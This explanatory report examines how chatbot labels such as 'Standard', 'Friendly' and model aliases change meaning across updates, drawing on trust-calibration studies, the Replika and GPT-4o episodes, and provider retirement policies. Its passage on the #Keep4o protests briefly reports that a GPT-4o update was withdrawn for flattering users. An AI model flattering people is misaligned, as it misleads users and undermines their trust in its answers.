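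Testing more labels produces more false alarms and costs more. If the auditor tests each of ChatGPT's seven personality options at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30 percent. Dividing the 5 percent threshold by seven corrects for this but makes real changes harder to detect. At the prices in the table, hourly checks of all seven options would cost about $15 a year with B3IT and about $1,000 a year with Model Equality Testing as published.

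The larger obstacle is that these methods depend on an API, while ChatGPT's personalities are options in an app. An outsider can copy a published preset into an API request, but the copy may differ from what OpenAI currently uses in the app. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) covers seven companies that offer both a chatbot and an API, and reports that none discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. A single check in the app itself would take 1,750 messages to collect ten replies to each of 25 prompts under all seven personalities.

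Automated testing may also break the provider's rules. Of the nine API providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied, six have terms that could restrict benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader restrictions on competing products, which might cover an independent test of whether "Friendly" still means the same thing.

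## How do users form trust in a label, and what happens when it changes?

Most people who choose "Standard" or "Friendly" learn what the setting is good for by using it rather than by running statistical tests, and they eventually stop checking some of its answers. Engineers and psychologists studied this process in autopilots and factory controls long before chatbots existed. Their work helps explain how an update can do harm even when it improves the system.

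### Trust that matches the system

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on how people rely on machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that may follow. People tend to rely on what they trust, but someone can trust a tool and still not use it, for instance when there is no time to switch it on.

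Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust can be too high or too low. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators had too little trust and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See add two finer measures, one of which is resolution, or how much trust varies when capability varies. Suppose the Low, Medium and High settings of a chatbot answer 60, 72 and 78 percent of questions correctly, and a user rates their trust in them at 80, 82 and 84 out of 100. Accuracy varies by 18 points but trust varies by only 4, so the resolution is poor.

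Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. Someone with high functional specificity might trust Standard for recipes but not for tax questions. Someone with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust when the system gets better or worse, while someone with low temporal specificity keeps an impression formed over months. An unchanged name encourages low temporal specificity because it gives users no reason to think the system has changed.

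The basis for trust also matters. Lee and See distinguish performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and report that trust is more fragile when it rests on only one of these. Chatbot users see a lot of the system's performance but very little of its process. Someone who has read OpenAI's description of Standard as a balance of speed and intelligence knows something about its purpose and could expect the amount of thinking to change, but someone who has only noticed that Standard usually gets their sums right has no such reason to expect it.

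### A rule that outlives the update

People turn this kind of experience into rules about when to check. Suppose checking a spreadsheet formula takes 2 minutes, and a wrong formula that slips through costs an hour. Checking is worthwhile if

chance of an error × 60 minutes > 2 minutes

which means an error rate above about 3.3 percent. After a few months with Standard, someone finds that it gets 2 percent of their formulas wrong, and stops checking. That is a sensible decision. Unchecked errors now cost an average of 1.2 minutes per formula, less than the 2 minutes that checking would take.

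Then an update raises the error rate to 6 percent. Unchecked errors now waste 3.6 minutes per formula, so the person should start checking again. But the label hasn't changed, and the person keeps skipping the check out of habit.

Users who have stopped checking may take a long time to notice that an update has made errors more common, because they miss most of the errors that would give them reason to check again. Suppose a user asks for five formulas a day and notices one error in ten without checking. They would notice an error about every 100 days before the update and about every 33 days after it. A month could pass before they notice the first one, and a single error could easily be bad luck.

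An update can also make a rule too cautious, such as when a team keeps using xhigh out of habit after a better model arrives. Anyone is unlikely to complain because the answers are fine, and the team would have to try a lower setting to discover the waste.

### A more accurate system and a worse team

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when an update breaks a rule of this kind. They had participants judge whether products on an assembly line were defective. In each round, an AI system recommended an answer, and participants could accept it or work out their own. They lost more by accepting a wrong recommendation than they gained by accepting a right one, so they did best if they learned where the AI tended to fail.

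Partway through the experiment, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one. When the new version made its mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust the old one, the human-AI team did worse than before. A graph in Microsoft's article about the research, *Creating better AI partners*, shows performance falling after the update at round 75.

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will have to return to the hospital. The system is 95 percent accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and acts on its wrong predictions.

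They call an update compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was right and the user had learned to trust it. Since a developer can't know what each user has learned, they measure compatibility over all the cases the old version got right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the doctor has 1,000 patients. The old version is right about 950 of them and the new version about 980, but all 20 of the new version's errors are on elderly patients the old version got right. Both versions are then right about the same 950 − 20 = 930 patients, so the compatibility score is 930 / 950, or 97.9 percent.

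Suppose the doctor had learned exactly which cases to double-check and caught all 50 of the old version's errors, so the doctor and the system together made no mistakes. After the update, the doctor keeps checking the same cases, which no longer need it, and accepts 20 wrong predictions about elderly patients. The team now makes 20 more errors than before, even though the system makes 30 fewer.

A different update is right about only 960 patients, but all 40 of its errors are among the 50 that the old version also got wrong. Its compatibility score is 950 / 950, or 100 percent. Although this update is less accurate than the other, the team still makes no mistakes, because the doctor already checks every case it gets wrong. What the user has learned therefore still holds after an update with a perfect score, but may not after one with a score just below perfect, depending on where the new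 errors fall.

The same score would work for a label. A tester could take the questions that Standard answered correctly last month and count how many it still answers correctly. The right answers that turned wrong in Ma and colleagues' study suggest that the score could be well below 100 percent. Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed a retraining method that penalizes new errors.

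Players in the assembly-line task immediately saw the result of each choice in money, so they could learn precisely where the AI failed. But people who ask a chatbot for advice often never learn whether it was right, so their idea of where Standard fails is probably vaguer. A vaguer idea is harder for an update to contradict, but also harder to correct through experience.

### What people say and what they do

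In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed the explanations that came with an AI's recommendations, but not the recommendations themselves. Participants recruited online each made 30 decisions, 15 before an update and 15 after it. In one experiment, they judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, and in two others, whether borrowers would default on loans. With every recommendation, they saw the two facts that had influenced it most, such as the borrower's credit score and income.

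In one experiment, researchers told participants after the first 15 decisions that the model was being updated. All participants then received the same recommendations but saw different explanations. One group's explanations matched what the old model would have given, another's matched partly, and the third's had almost nothing in common with it. Any difference between the groups could therefore come only from the explanations.

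The new explanations had no reliable effect on how often people's final decisions agreed with the AI's recommendations, but they did affect satisfaction in the loan experiments. One group of 394 participants began with explanations that made little sense to most people, such as the borrower's home state and the month of the loan. When sensible ones replaced these, satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations compared with participants whose explanations stayed the same. A second group of 412 began with sensible explanations, and satisfaction fell by 0.39 when they became odd. Reported trust moved in the same directions, but by smaller amounts that could just about have been due to chance. Among the 361 people who judged mushrooms, neither satisfaction nor trust changed reliably, perhaps because few knew enough about mushrooms to find an explanation odd.

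People's stated trust can thus change while their reliance stays the same. If OpenAI asked users whether they still trusted Standard, it would not learn whether they had started checking its answers. However, the study doesn't show how reliance responds to a change in quality, because the participants never learned whether the recommendations were right.

Wang and Yin also tested what people had learned about the old model. They had chosen the first 15 tasks so that the model repeated three simple patterns, such as predicting that a mushroom with a smooth cap and closely spaced gills is poisonous. In each experiment, fewer than 30 percent of participants correctly answered all three questions about these patterns. People who use "Medium" for varied tasks probably know even less about where it works.

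Among those who did answer all three questions, the more people thought the explanations had changed, the more accurate they believed the new model to be, although nobody had told them it was better. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect updates to be improvements because companies advertise new versions that way. If so, telling users only that Standard has been updated could raise their trust in it when that trust should fall.

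### A setting that does nothing

A person can even be satisfied with a setting that has no real effect. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a "popularity" slider for a Twitter feed. The slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, even when it only put posts in random order. When the posts didn't fit the setting, participants easily found reasons to think they did.

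Vaccaro later joined a larger test of the same idea, which found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 American adults browse a feed for 60 seconds. Some had no setting, some had a working popularity slider, some had a placebo slider that shuffled the posts, and others had a button that swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was the equivalent of 0.13 points on the 7-point scale, in favor of the working slider. Follow-up experiments with 123 people browsing their own Twitter feeds also found only small differences.

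Hsu and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the gap. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so even a random slider was useful because moving it let people see more posts. In the newer experiment, people could scroll instead. The 1-point effect in the first study may therefore have been partly a response to the real benefit of seeing more posts.

Even with this weaker result, users' reports alone can't show that a label works. Most people in the newer study never touched their slider, but those who did felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied, whether or not the slider worked. The estimated effect on feeling in control was, if anything, a little larger for the placebo.

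If people who choose "Friendly" say its replies are friendly, the name may have influenced them. A fairer test would show people pairs of replies, one written with the setting on and one with it off, and ask which is friendlier without saying which is which. If they picked the "Friendly" reply only half the time, the setting would make no difference they could perceive. Effort levels are probably more prone to a placebo effect than personalities, because the extra thinking is mostly hidden and a longer wait can itself suggest a more careful answer.

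Expectations can also make a working setting seem worse, which researchers call a nocebo effect. Someone who reads that OpenAI has cut the thinking time at Standard may start finding fault with answers that are as good as before. A wave of complaints is therefore a reason to measure answer quality, but doesn't by itself show that quality has dropped. When users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic investigated and found real causes.

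### When a companion changes

People are more likely to get attached to a chatbot's personality than to an effort level. The best-studied case is Replika, an AI companion app. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that paying subscribers can choose a named relationship, such as friend, partner, spouse or mentor, and that roughly half of all users are in a romantic relationship with their companion.

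On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay for users in every country. Companions that used to reciprocate now replied "let's change the subject". A subscriber who had picked "partner" or "spouse" kept the same label, but it no longer included the erotic roleplay it had included the day before.

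Users reportedly didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Many wrote on Reddit and Discord about feeling rejected and heartbroken, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, the company let people who had signed up before February 1 go back to their original companions.

De Freitas and colleagues surveyed active users, who said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology. The 101 people in the first survey came from Replika Reddit groups, and the researchers don't claim that they represent the public. The researchers also compared posts from before and after the update and ran controlled experiments. They conclude that the update caused reactions typical of losing a partner, including mourning and worse mental health.

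De Freitas and colleagues' explanation is that users saw the companion as having lost its identity. Earlier research had found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and less by memory. By that reasoning, a chatbot that remembers every past conversation but turns cold could feel more like a stranger than one that forgets them but stays warm. De Freitas and colleagues also expected that adding a feature could do similar harm. For example, letting a companion talk with many people at once might make it more capable but make each user's relationship with it feel less personal.

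### The protests over GPT-4o

In early August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and cut off most users' access to the old one. According to The Decoder, thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, with petitions and testimonials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and the company brought the model back as an option.

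The reprieve lasted about six months. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026. Three days earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to build their own versions of the model through the API, where it was still available.

Many people used the model name "GPT-4o" as if it named a behavior setting, because choosing it was how they asked for a certain warmth. When the name disappeared from the menu, they knew what they had lost and could demand it back. If OpenAI had kept the name but used it for GPT-5, these users would have lost the same warmth and had a much harder time proving it.

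The episode also shows why a provider might not want to keep a personality fixed. GPT-5 was reportedly colder than GPT-4o but also less sycophantic, and OpenAI had been forced to withdraw a GPT-4o update that April because of its flattery. Some of what users missed may have been behavior that OpenAI had good reason to reduce. Bringing back GPT-4o let those users choose it again, but also kept its faults in use.

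### What the posts can show

Most of the evidence about these protests comes from what people wrote online. According to The Decoder, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o movement and found that users grieved for the model much as people grieve for a dead friend. The study describes the protesters well, but it can't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users because every post came from the movement.

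*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study in which De Freitas and his colleagues used a broader sample. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit groups about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and the 30 days after each update.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How the change arrived | Abruptly | OpenAI advertised it in advance |
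| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Mentions of mental health, among posts about loss | About 20% | About 15% |

The timing makes this evidence stronger than a collection of complaints. The Replika change followed a regulator's order, so worsening mood among users can't have caused it, and the posts from the month before provide a baseline. But the percentages describe posts, and the people posting may have changed. Suppose a forum has 100 posts in a normal month, 20 of them negative. After an update, angry people who don't usually write there add 20 negative posts. The negative share rises from 20 percent to 33 percent (40 of 120), the same rise as in the ChatGPT groups, although none of the regular users has changed their mind.

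De Freitas acknowledges that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than average, and that a word like "depressed" in a post is not a diagnosis. De Freitas expects the average person to react less strongly.

Shang and Liu (2025), in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, found a much smaller change after the release of GPT-5. They analyzed 22,411 comments from Reddit groups about AI, including general ones such as r/MachineLearning. Average sentiment stayed positive, falling from 0.479 to 0.435 on a scale from −1 to 1. The share of comments raising concerns about performance grew from 11 to 13 percent.

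This study is weak evidence. Only 937 of the comments date from before the release. AI models did most of the research, and some of the figures conflict, such as the number of user types, which the paper gives as both ten and eleven. It also reports that GPT-5's replies to a set of test prompts averaged 8 in length, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o, and treats this as support for users' complaints about a changed personality. More likely, the test failed, since a chatbot whose replies were that short would have been useless.

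The small change is still compatible with the larger one De Freitas and his colleagues found, because they used a different measure and studied groups devoted to the products in question, where attached users are more likely to gather. Together, the two studies suggest that the switch to GPT-5 deeply upset some people, while the mood of the wider discussion about AI barely changed.

The posts also show how people feel about a change, which is different from whether their trust is well calibrated. A person who writes sadly that ChatGPT has become cold may have an entirely accurate view of the new model, while the person in the spreadsheet example is content but poorly calibrated. Experiments such as those by Bansal and colleagues come closer to measuring poor calibration, because they record whether people accept wrong recommendations. However, they involve short, artificial tasks, and no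 one had months to grow attached to the system.

### Does telling people help?

None of these studies tests whether it helps to tell users when a setting changes, because none compares people who heard about an update with people who didn't. Wang and Yin told all their participants. Negative posts rose less for ChatGPT after GPT-5, which OpenAI had advertised in advance, than for Replika after its abrupt change. But Replika users were also more likely to be in romantic relationships with the product, which could explain the difference by itself.

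The Claude Code episode doesn't settle the matter either, because it is unclear why most users kept the lower default after Anthropic's notices.

The content of a notice probably matters more than whether there is one. Suppose the person who stopped checking formulas also uses Standard for translations, where the error rate has stayed at 1 percent. A notice that Standard now does less reasoning might lead them to check everything. That would be right for the formulas, but checking a translation takes 2 minutes and saves an average of only 0.6 minutes. They would go from trusting Standard too much with formulas to trusting it too little with translations. In Lee and See's terms, the notice needs functional specificity, so it should specify which kinds of work have become less reliable.

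Microsoft reaches the related conclusion that developers can often make an update more compatible without losing much accuracy. When compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, they have to find an efficient way to explain to users how the model has changed.

Explaining a change to an AI companion may affect users' distress as well as how well calibrated their trust is. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum of research from the MIT Media Lab, reports that distress depended less on the technical change than on how users interpreted it. Many thought of their companion as separate from the company that ran it, and could believe it still existed but the company had trapped or censored it. When the loss seemed reversible, some users became stuck trying to restore the old personality from archived chats.

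De Freitas and colleagues expected that people would feel less loss if they had a chance to restore the original companion. A real option to go back, like the one Replika gave its earlier users, may well have that effect. But a vague hint that the old personality might return could keep people waiting for it. A provider that doesn't intend to bring a personality back would do better to say so plainly.

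None of the experiments described here changed what a named chatbot setting did while people were using it. Hsu and colleagues came close with sliders that worked for some people and shuffled posts for others, but each person saw only one version in the main experiment. Bansal and colleagues changed the system partway through, but their participants had not chosen a setting by name.

An experiment could combine the two designs. Participants would answer questions using "Standard" and get feedback until they had settled on which answers to check. The researchers would then make the setting less accurate on one type of question for half of the participants, and tell half of each group that there had been an update. If the notice restored calibration, the participants who received it would check more of the answers that had become unreliable, but no more of the others.

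## What do version numbers and retirement policies protect?

Developers who use a model through its API can often delay an update by requesting a dated snapshot, a practice called pinning. People who use a chatbot app usually get whichever model the provider has assigned to the menu option that day. Most users in both groups eventually lose the old behavior, but developers tend to keep it longer.

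### What pinning fixes and what it leaves open

Pinning keeps the model's weights the same, so the model still responds to "low" or "concise" as it learned to in training. It also protects developers from a new model's defaults. According to OpenAI's API *Changelog* (2026), the default reasoning effort was medium on GPT-5, "none" on GPT-5.1 and medium on GPT-5.5. A developer who had never set the level and moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have turned reasoning off without meaning to.

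The software around the weights can still change. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised developers who use images to rerun their tests. When it fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 in March, it told developers they didn't need to do anything.

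A bug can also change what a named setting does. Until January 9, 2026, developers who edited pictures with gpt-image-1.5 could set fidelity to "low" and get high fidelity instead. Pinning would probably not have helped, because the fault seems to have been in how the API handled the setting.

Developers write their own system prompts in the API, so they can keep those fixed too. In ChatGPT, OpenAI writes the system prompt and decides which model handles each message, sometimes overriding the user's selection. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant even if the user had selected a different non-reasoning model. In March 2026, it made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

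### Names that move

An alias causes little trouble if the provider announces each move and keeps the old snapshot available. On January 13, 2026, OpenAI pointed several aliases for audio and video models at newer snapshots and listed the old ones' identifiers. Developers who preferred the earlier voice of gpt-4o-mini-tts, which turns text into speech, could request its March 2025 snapshot. That option was due to last only about six months. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post reproducing an email from OpenAI, gives July 23 as the snapshot's shutdown date.

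OpenAI handled ChatGPT's Instant model differently. A new or updated version of Instant also reached the API six times in the first half of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Change in ChatGPT | API name affected |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant updated | gpt-5.2-chat-latest |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant released | gpt-5.3-chat-latest, a new name |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant updated | gpt-5.3-chat-latest |
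| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant released | chat-latest, a new name |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant updated | chat-latest |
| June 24 | GPT-5.5 Instant updated | chat-latest |

OpenAI listed no changes to gpt-5.2 or gpt-5.5 on these dates, so developers who used those names kept the same models. Those who used the chat names got the new tone at once, and OpenAI listed no dated snapshot they could return to. Even gpt-5.3-chat-latest, which has a version number in its name, changed 13 days after its release. OpenAI recommends its main models for production use and describes chat-latest as a way to test recent improvements.

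The definition of chat-latest has changed too. In May and June it pointed to the latest Instant model in ChatGPT. Since August, it has pointed to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers, and OpenAI later added business customers to the description.

These aliases follow the model but not the rest of the app. For example, ChatGPT's system prompt changed on January 22, but the changelog has no matching entry for gpt-5.2-chat-latest. A developer who used that alias to reproduce what ChatGPT users were getting would have missed the change.

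In July 2026, Google promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind a "latest" alias, but by October it promised this only for breaking changes. Its migration notices use that term for changes such as removed parameters and stricter checks on requests. If "concise" replies became a third longer, no program would crash, so Google might not email developers about it.

### What app users can keep

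ChatGPT users have sometimes been able to choose an older model for a while. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 in 30 days and o3, one of its reasoning models, in 90 days. It did not explain why o3 got more time. Both models had limited use, and only paying users could select them, through a settings menu. Before a model is retired, users can ask it and the new model the same questions and adjust to the differences.

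GPT-4o got less time than either. After the protests of August 2025, Altman had assured users of ample notice before the model's retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). OpenAI announced the retirement 15 days in advance. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model. Those subscribers didn't know for most of that extra time when the model would be retired.

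When OpenAI retires a model from ChatGPT, users keep their conversations and continue them on a newer model. On March 11, 2026, OpenAI moved chats that had used GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant, and chats that had used GPT-5.1 Thinking or Pro to the GPT-5.4 models with the same labels. This preserves a user's history and their rough preference for speed or depth, but it does not ensure that the next reply will resemble the previous one.

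According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the retirement also applied to GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT that users build with their own instructions. Someone who had spent weeks adjusting those instructions for GPT-5.1 had to check them again on a different model. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs until April 3, seven weeks after other users lost it.

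GPT-5 lasted about six months in ChatGPT, from August 2025 to February 2026, while its dated API snapshot was due to last sixteen months. Free users of Google's Gemini app have less control over the model because Google moved them to "Auto" models in October 2026 (Li, 2026, *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*).

An app can also keep users on the model they chose. When GPT-6 Sol and Luna reached OpenAI's coding tool Codex in September 2026, OpenAI kept the desktop app on any model the user had selected manually. Selecting a model there pins it for as long as it remains available.

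### Notice periods and dead names

The table compares how much notice the three companies have given in recent cases and what happened to requests or chats afterward.

| Service | Notice of retirement | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | About 3 to 6 months | Requests fail |
| ChatGPT | 15 to 90 days | GPT-5.1 chats moved to newer models |
| Anthropic API | 60 to 189 days | Requests fail |
| Gemini API | Up to 103 days, and sometimes none in the release notes | A newer model often replies |

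OpenAI's figures come from its 2026 announcements. In April, for example, it gave three months' notice for two research models, and in August, six months' notice for several speech transcription models. After a snapshot's shutdown date, requests for it return an error, according to Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters*.

An alias usually stops working when the provider retires its only snapshot. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether gpt-5-mini would keep working after OpenAI shut down gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 in December 2026. Another member replied that the short name was just a pointer to the dated model. The developer had hoped to avoid the recommended replacement because it cost more, which would matter for an app that sorts large volumes of text.

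As of May 2026, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It also gave each active model a tentative earliest retirement date, usually about a year after release. Claude Haiku 3 got exactly 60 days' notice and Claude Opus 3 got 189. Anthropic warns that models awaiting retirement are likely to be less reliable than active ones, so a developer who uses one until its last day may have more outages.

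In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes it possible to bring old behavior back, but gives users no right to it. So far, Anthropic has described one exception, Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of the Claude app, and to API customers on request. It made no such commitment for other models.

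### When a newer model replies under an old name

Google advises most developers to use stable names, such as gemini-3.6-flash, and says stable models "usually don't change". But on October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.5-flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It had released 3.7 Flash eight weeks earlier. The release notes contain no earlier warning, although Google may have sent one by email.

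Google had presented 3.6 Flash as a response to developers' feedback that 3.5 Flash was wordy. Apps that still requested 3.5 Flash therefore probably began to get shorter replies. A developer who had added "be concise" to correct the wordiness would now be sending that instruction to a model that no longer needed it.

The same thing happened with the Gemini 2.5 models. On September 18, Google told developers that it had not deprecated these models and would serve them "until further notice". It gave that notice about six weeks later. From December 1, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In the new model, named thinking levels replaced the thinking budget, which developers had set as a number of tokens, so those who had chosen a number for its fixed meaning now had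 to choose a named level.

Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a silent reroute is worse for developers than a shutdown. A shutdown produces an obvious error on the first day. After a reroute, some requests fail because they use settings the new model rejects, but most still succeed, so a developer who missed the notice may not realize that a different model is replying.

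That argument is persuasive for an app that sorts medical records, where a wrong answer can do more harm than a missing one. It is weaker for a recipe app that nobody maintains, whose users would rather have a slightly different answer than an error message. Google could let developers choose by adding a request option that makes the call fail if the named model is gone.

Google uses both approaches. Requests to retired models on its enterprise cloud platform produce errors, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. Retirement dates can also differ. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer pointed out that one Google page gave October 20, 2026 for that model while another said it had no shutdown date.

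Rerouting a name to another model also makes customers suspicious of names that may be accurate. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, a customer of the hosting company Vercel complained that its "gemini-3-pro" performed like Gemini 3.1 Pro in tests. Google had shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March, after 11 days' notice, and redirected its name to the 3.1 model. The customer's tests can't prove which model Vercel was serving, but Google's redirect made the suspicion reasonable.

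### Why software version numbers fit badly

Developers of ordinary software have a widely used convention for this problem, called semantic versioning. Each release has three numbers, such as 2.4.1. Developers raise the first, or major, number when a change could break programs that rely on the software, the second, or minor, number when they add something without breaking existing uses, and the third, or patch, number when they fix a bug. A program written for version 2.4.1 should therefore work with 2.5.0, but its developer needs to check that it still works before moving to 3.0.0.

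Model names look like semantic version numbers but don't follow the same rules. OpenAI tells developers in its *Model guidance* to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family, although the number suggests a minor step from GPT-5.4. OpenAI also changed the default effort from medium in GPT-5 to none in GPT-5.1, which would probably count as a major change under semantic versioning for anyone who relied on the default.

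Providers could number models more strictly, but the numbering convention depends on a specification. The developers of a sorting program can specify exactly what it should do with any list, and an update breaks that promise if the program no longer does so. But nobody can write down the right "concise" reply to every possible question. A provider can test a sample of questions, but an update that passes may still change the replies to others.

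Users also come to depend on behavior that nobody promised. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law, after the engineer Hyrum Wright. Once a system has enough users, every behavior they can observe will have somebody relying on it. GPT-4's switch from "[yes]" to "[Yes]" in 2023 could break programs that expected the lowercase letter, even though OpenAI had never promised it. A bug fix can also break a prompt that a developer wrote to work around the bug.

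A provider that promised to preserve every such habit would have to label almost every update major, so users would learn nothing from the version number. But the way a model behaves could change completely in a minor release if the provider promised only to preserve the format of requests and replies, which is mostly what Google's notices of breaking changes cover.

Some settings are simple enough to avoid this difficulty. OpenAI defines "high" image detail on GPT-5.5 as at most 2,500,000 pixels, with no side longer than 2,048. It also says that "low" now shrinks large images more than it did on earlier models. A developer can check rules like these by measurement, and OpenAI could number changes to them as it would for any other software.

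### A version number for "concise"

A provider could bring "concise" closer to this by numbering the setting separately from the model. It would publish a short definition, for example that the median reply to a fixed set of 500 everyday questions is between 135 and 165 words. It would raise the patch number when it changed how it produced the effect, the minor number when it added a promise, and the major number when it changed or weakened one. Here is an invented change log:

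| Version | What changed | Median reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | First definition, 135 to 165 words | 150 words |
| 1.0.1 | New model and rewritten prompt text | 156 words |
| 1.1.0 | Replies now keep any safety warning in the default reply | 158 words |
| 2.0.0 | Length becomes half that of the default reply | 200 words |

Everyone on version 1 would get the first two updates automatically, because the old promise still holds. Version 2 replaces a fixed length with a ratio, so the provider would ask before moving anyone to it. The menu could still show just "Concise" and let users click to see the version number and the log. Developers could request "concise 1" by name.

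The provider would have to compare each release with the setting's definition, not just with the previous release. If each version only had to be within 10 percent of the one before, five updates could lengthen a 150-word reply to about 240 words without breaking the rule.

Numbering the setting would also let a provider retire a model and still offer "concise 1" on its successor, if it could retune the new model to fit the definition. This would cost much less than running the old model forever.

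How much users can learn from a version number depends on how the setting is defined. The January 2026 cut to Standard would have required a new major version if OpenAI had promised a certain amount of thinking, but only a patch if it had promised the best current balance of speed and quality. Either way, users would have known which promise they had. If the definition of Extended had included its thinking time, a check against that definition could also have caught the accidental cut before release.

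No definition of a setting would cover everything people value in a model. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer regretted losing a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the only model that had done one task in their app reliably. They reported that Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90 percent of the time on that task, though this is one person's experience. A promise about length or tone would not have helped this developer.

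### The case for each kind of label

OpenAI says it tunes each model independently to what works best for users. One practical reason, according to its advice on GPT-5.5, is that older prompts often spell out steps that earlier models needed, and these can add noise or make answers mechanical on the newer model. Freezing the prompt text behind a preset could therefore make the preset worse.

This is a strong argument against freezing the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the effect should change. A provider would also use retuning to keep "concise" at 150 words on a new model.

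OpenAI gave no figures for its other reason, that users prefer faster responses. Even if most users do, those who deliberately picked a slower level may not. Test users had also seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o update, which is another reason to be cautious about relying on user preferences.

Cost is the best argument for retiring models. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Each model in a menu also needs support, testing and safety monitoring, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. This argument doesn't apply when a setting changes within one model. OpenAI was already serving GPT-5.2 in January, so keeping the old Standard setting would have required more computation per answer but not another model.

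Critics reply that users who choose a label are choosing a behavior they already know. They have tried it, perhaps for months, and decided what to use it for. On this view, a provider that changes the behavior but keeps the label replaces the user's decision with its own, even if the new behavior is better for most people.

Both sides are right about different users. People who never open the menu have left the decision to the provider, and they probably want a default that follows the best current behavior. The provider needs a better reason to change a setting that someone chose over the default. The setting's name also matters, because a person who chooses "Latest" or "Max" is asking for something that changes with updates, while "Low" and "Concise" sound like fixed amounts.

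The case for keeping the meaning of labels fixed has become stronger as providers withdraw old models. eWeek reports that OpenAI wants people to adjust ChatGPT with base styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth, instead of going back to an older model. If "Friendly" is the replacement for former GPT-4o users, a later change to how it behaves would take that away too.

### Offering both

A provider could offer a fixed and a floating version of the same label, as it already does with model snapshots and aliases. The floating version would be the default, and the few people who needed the old behavior could use the fixed version for a stated period.

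Demand for older models may be small. OpenAI reported that, before it announced GPT-4o's retirement, only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily ChatGPT users. If OpenAI counted all users, the figure understates demand among those who could choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

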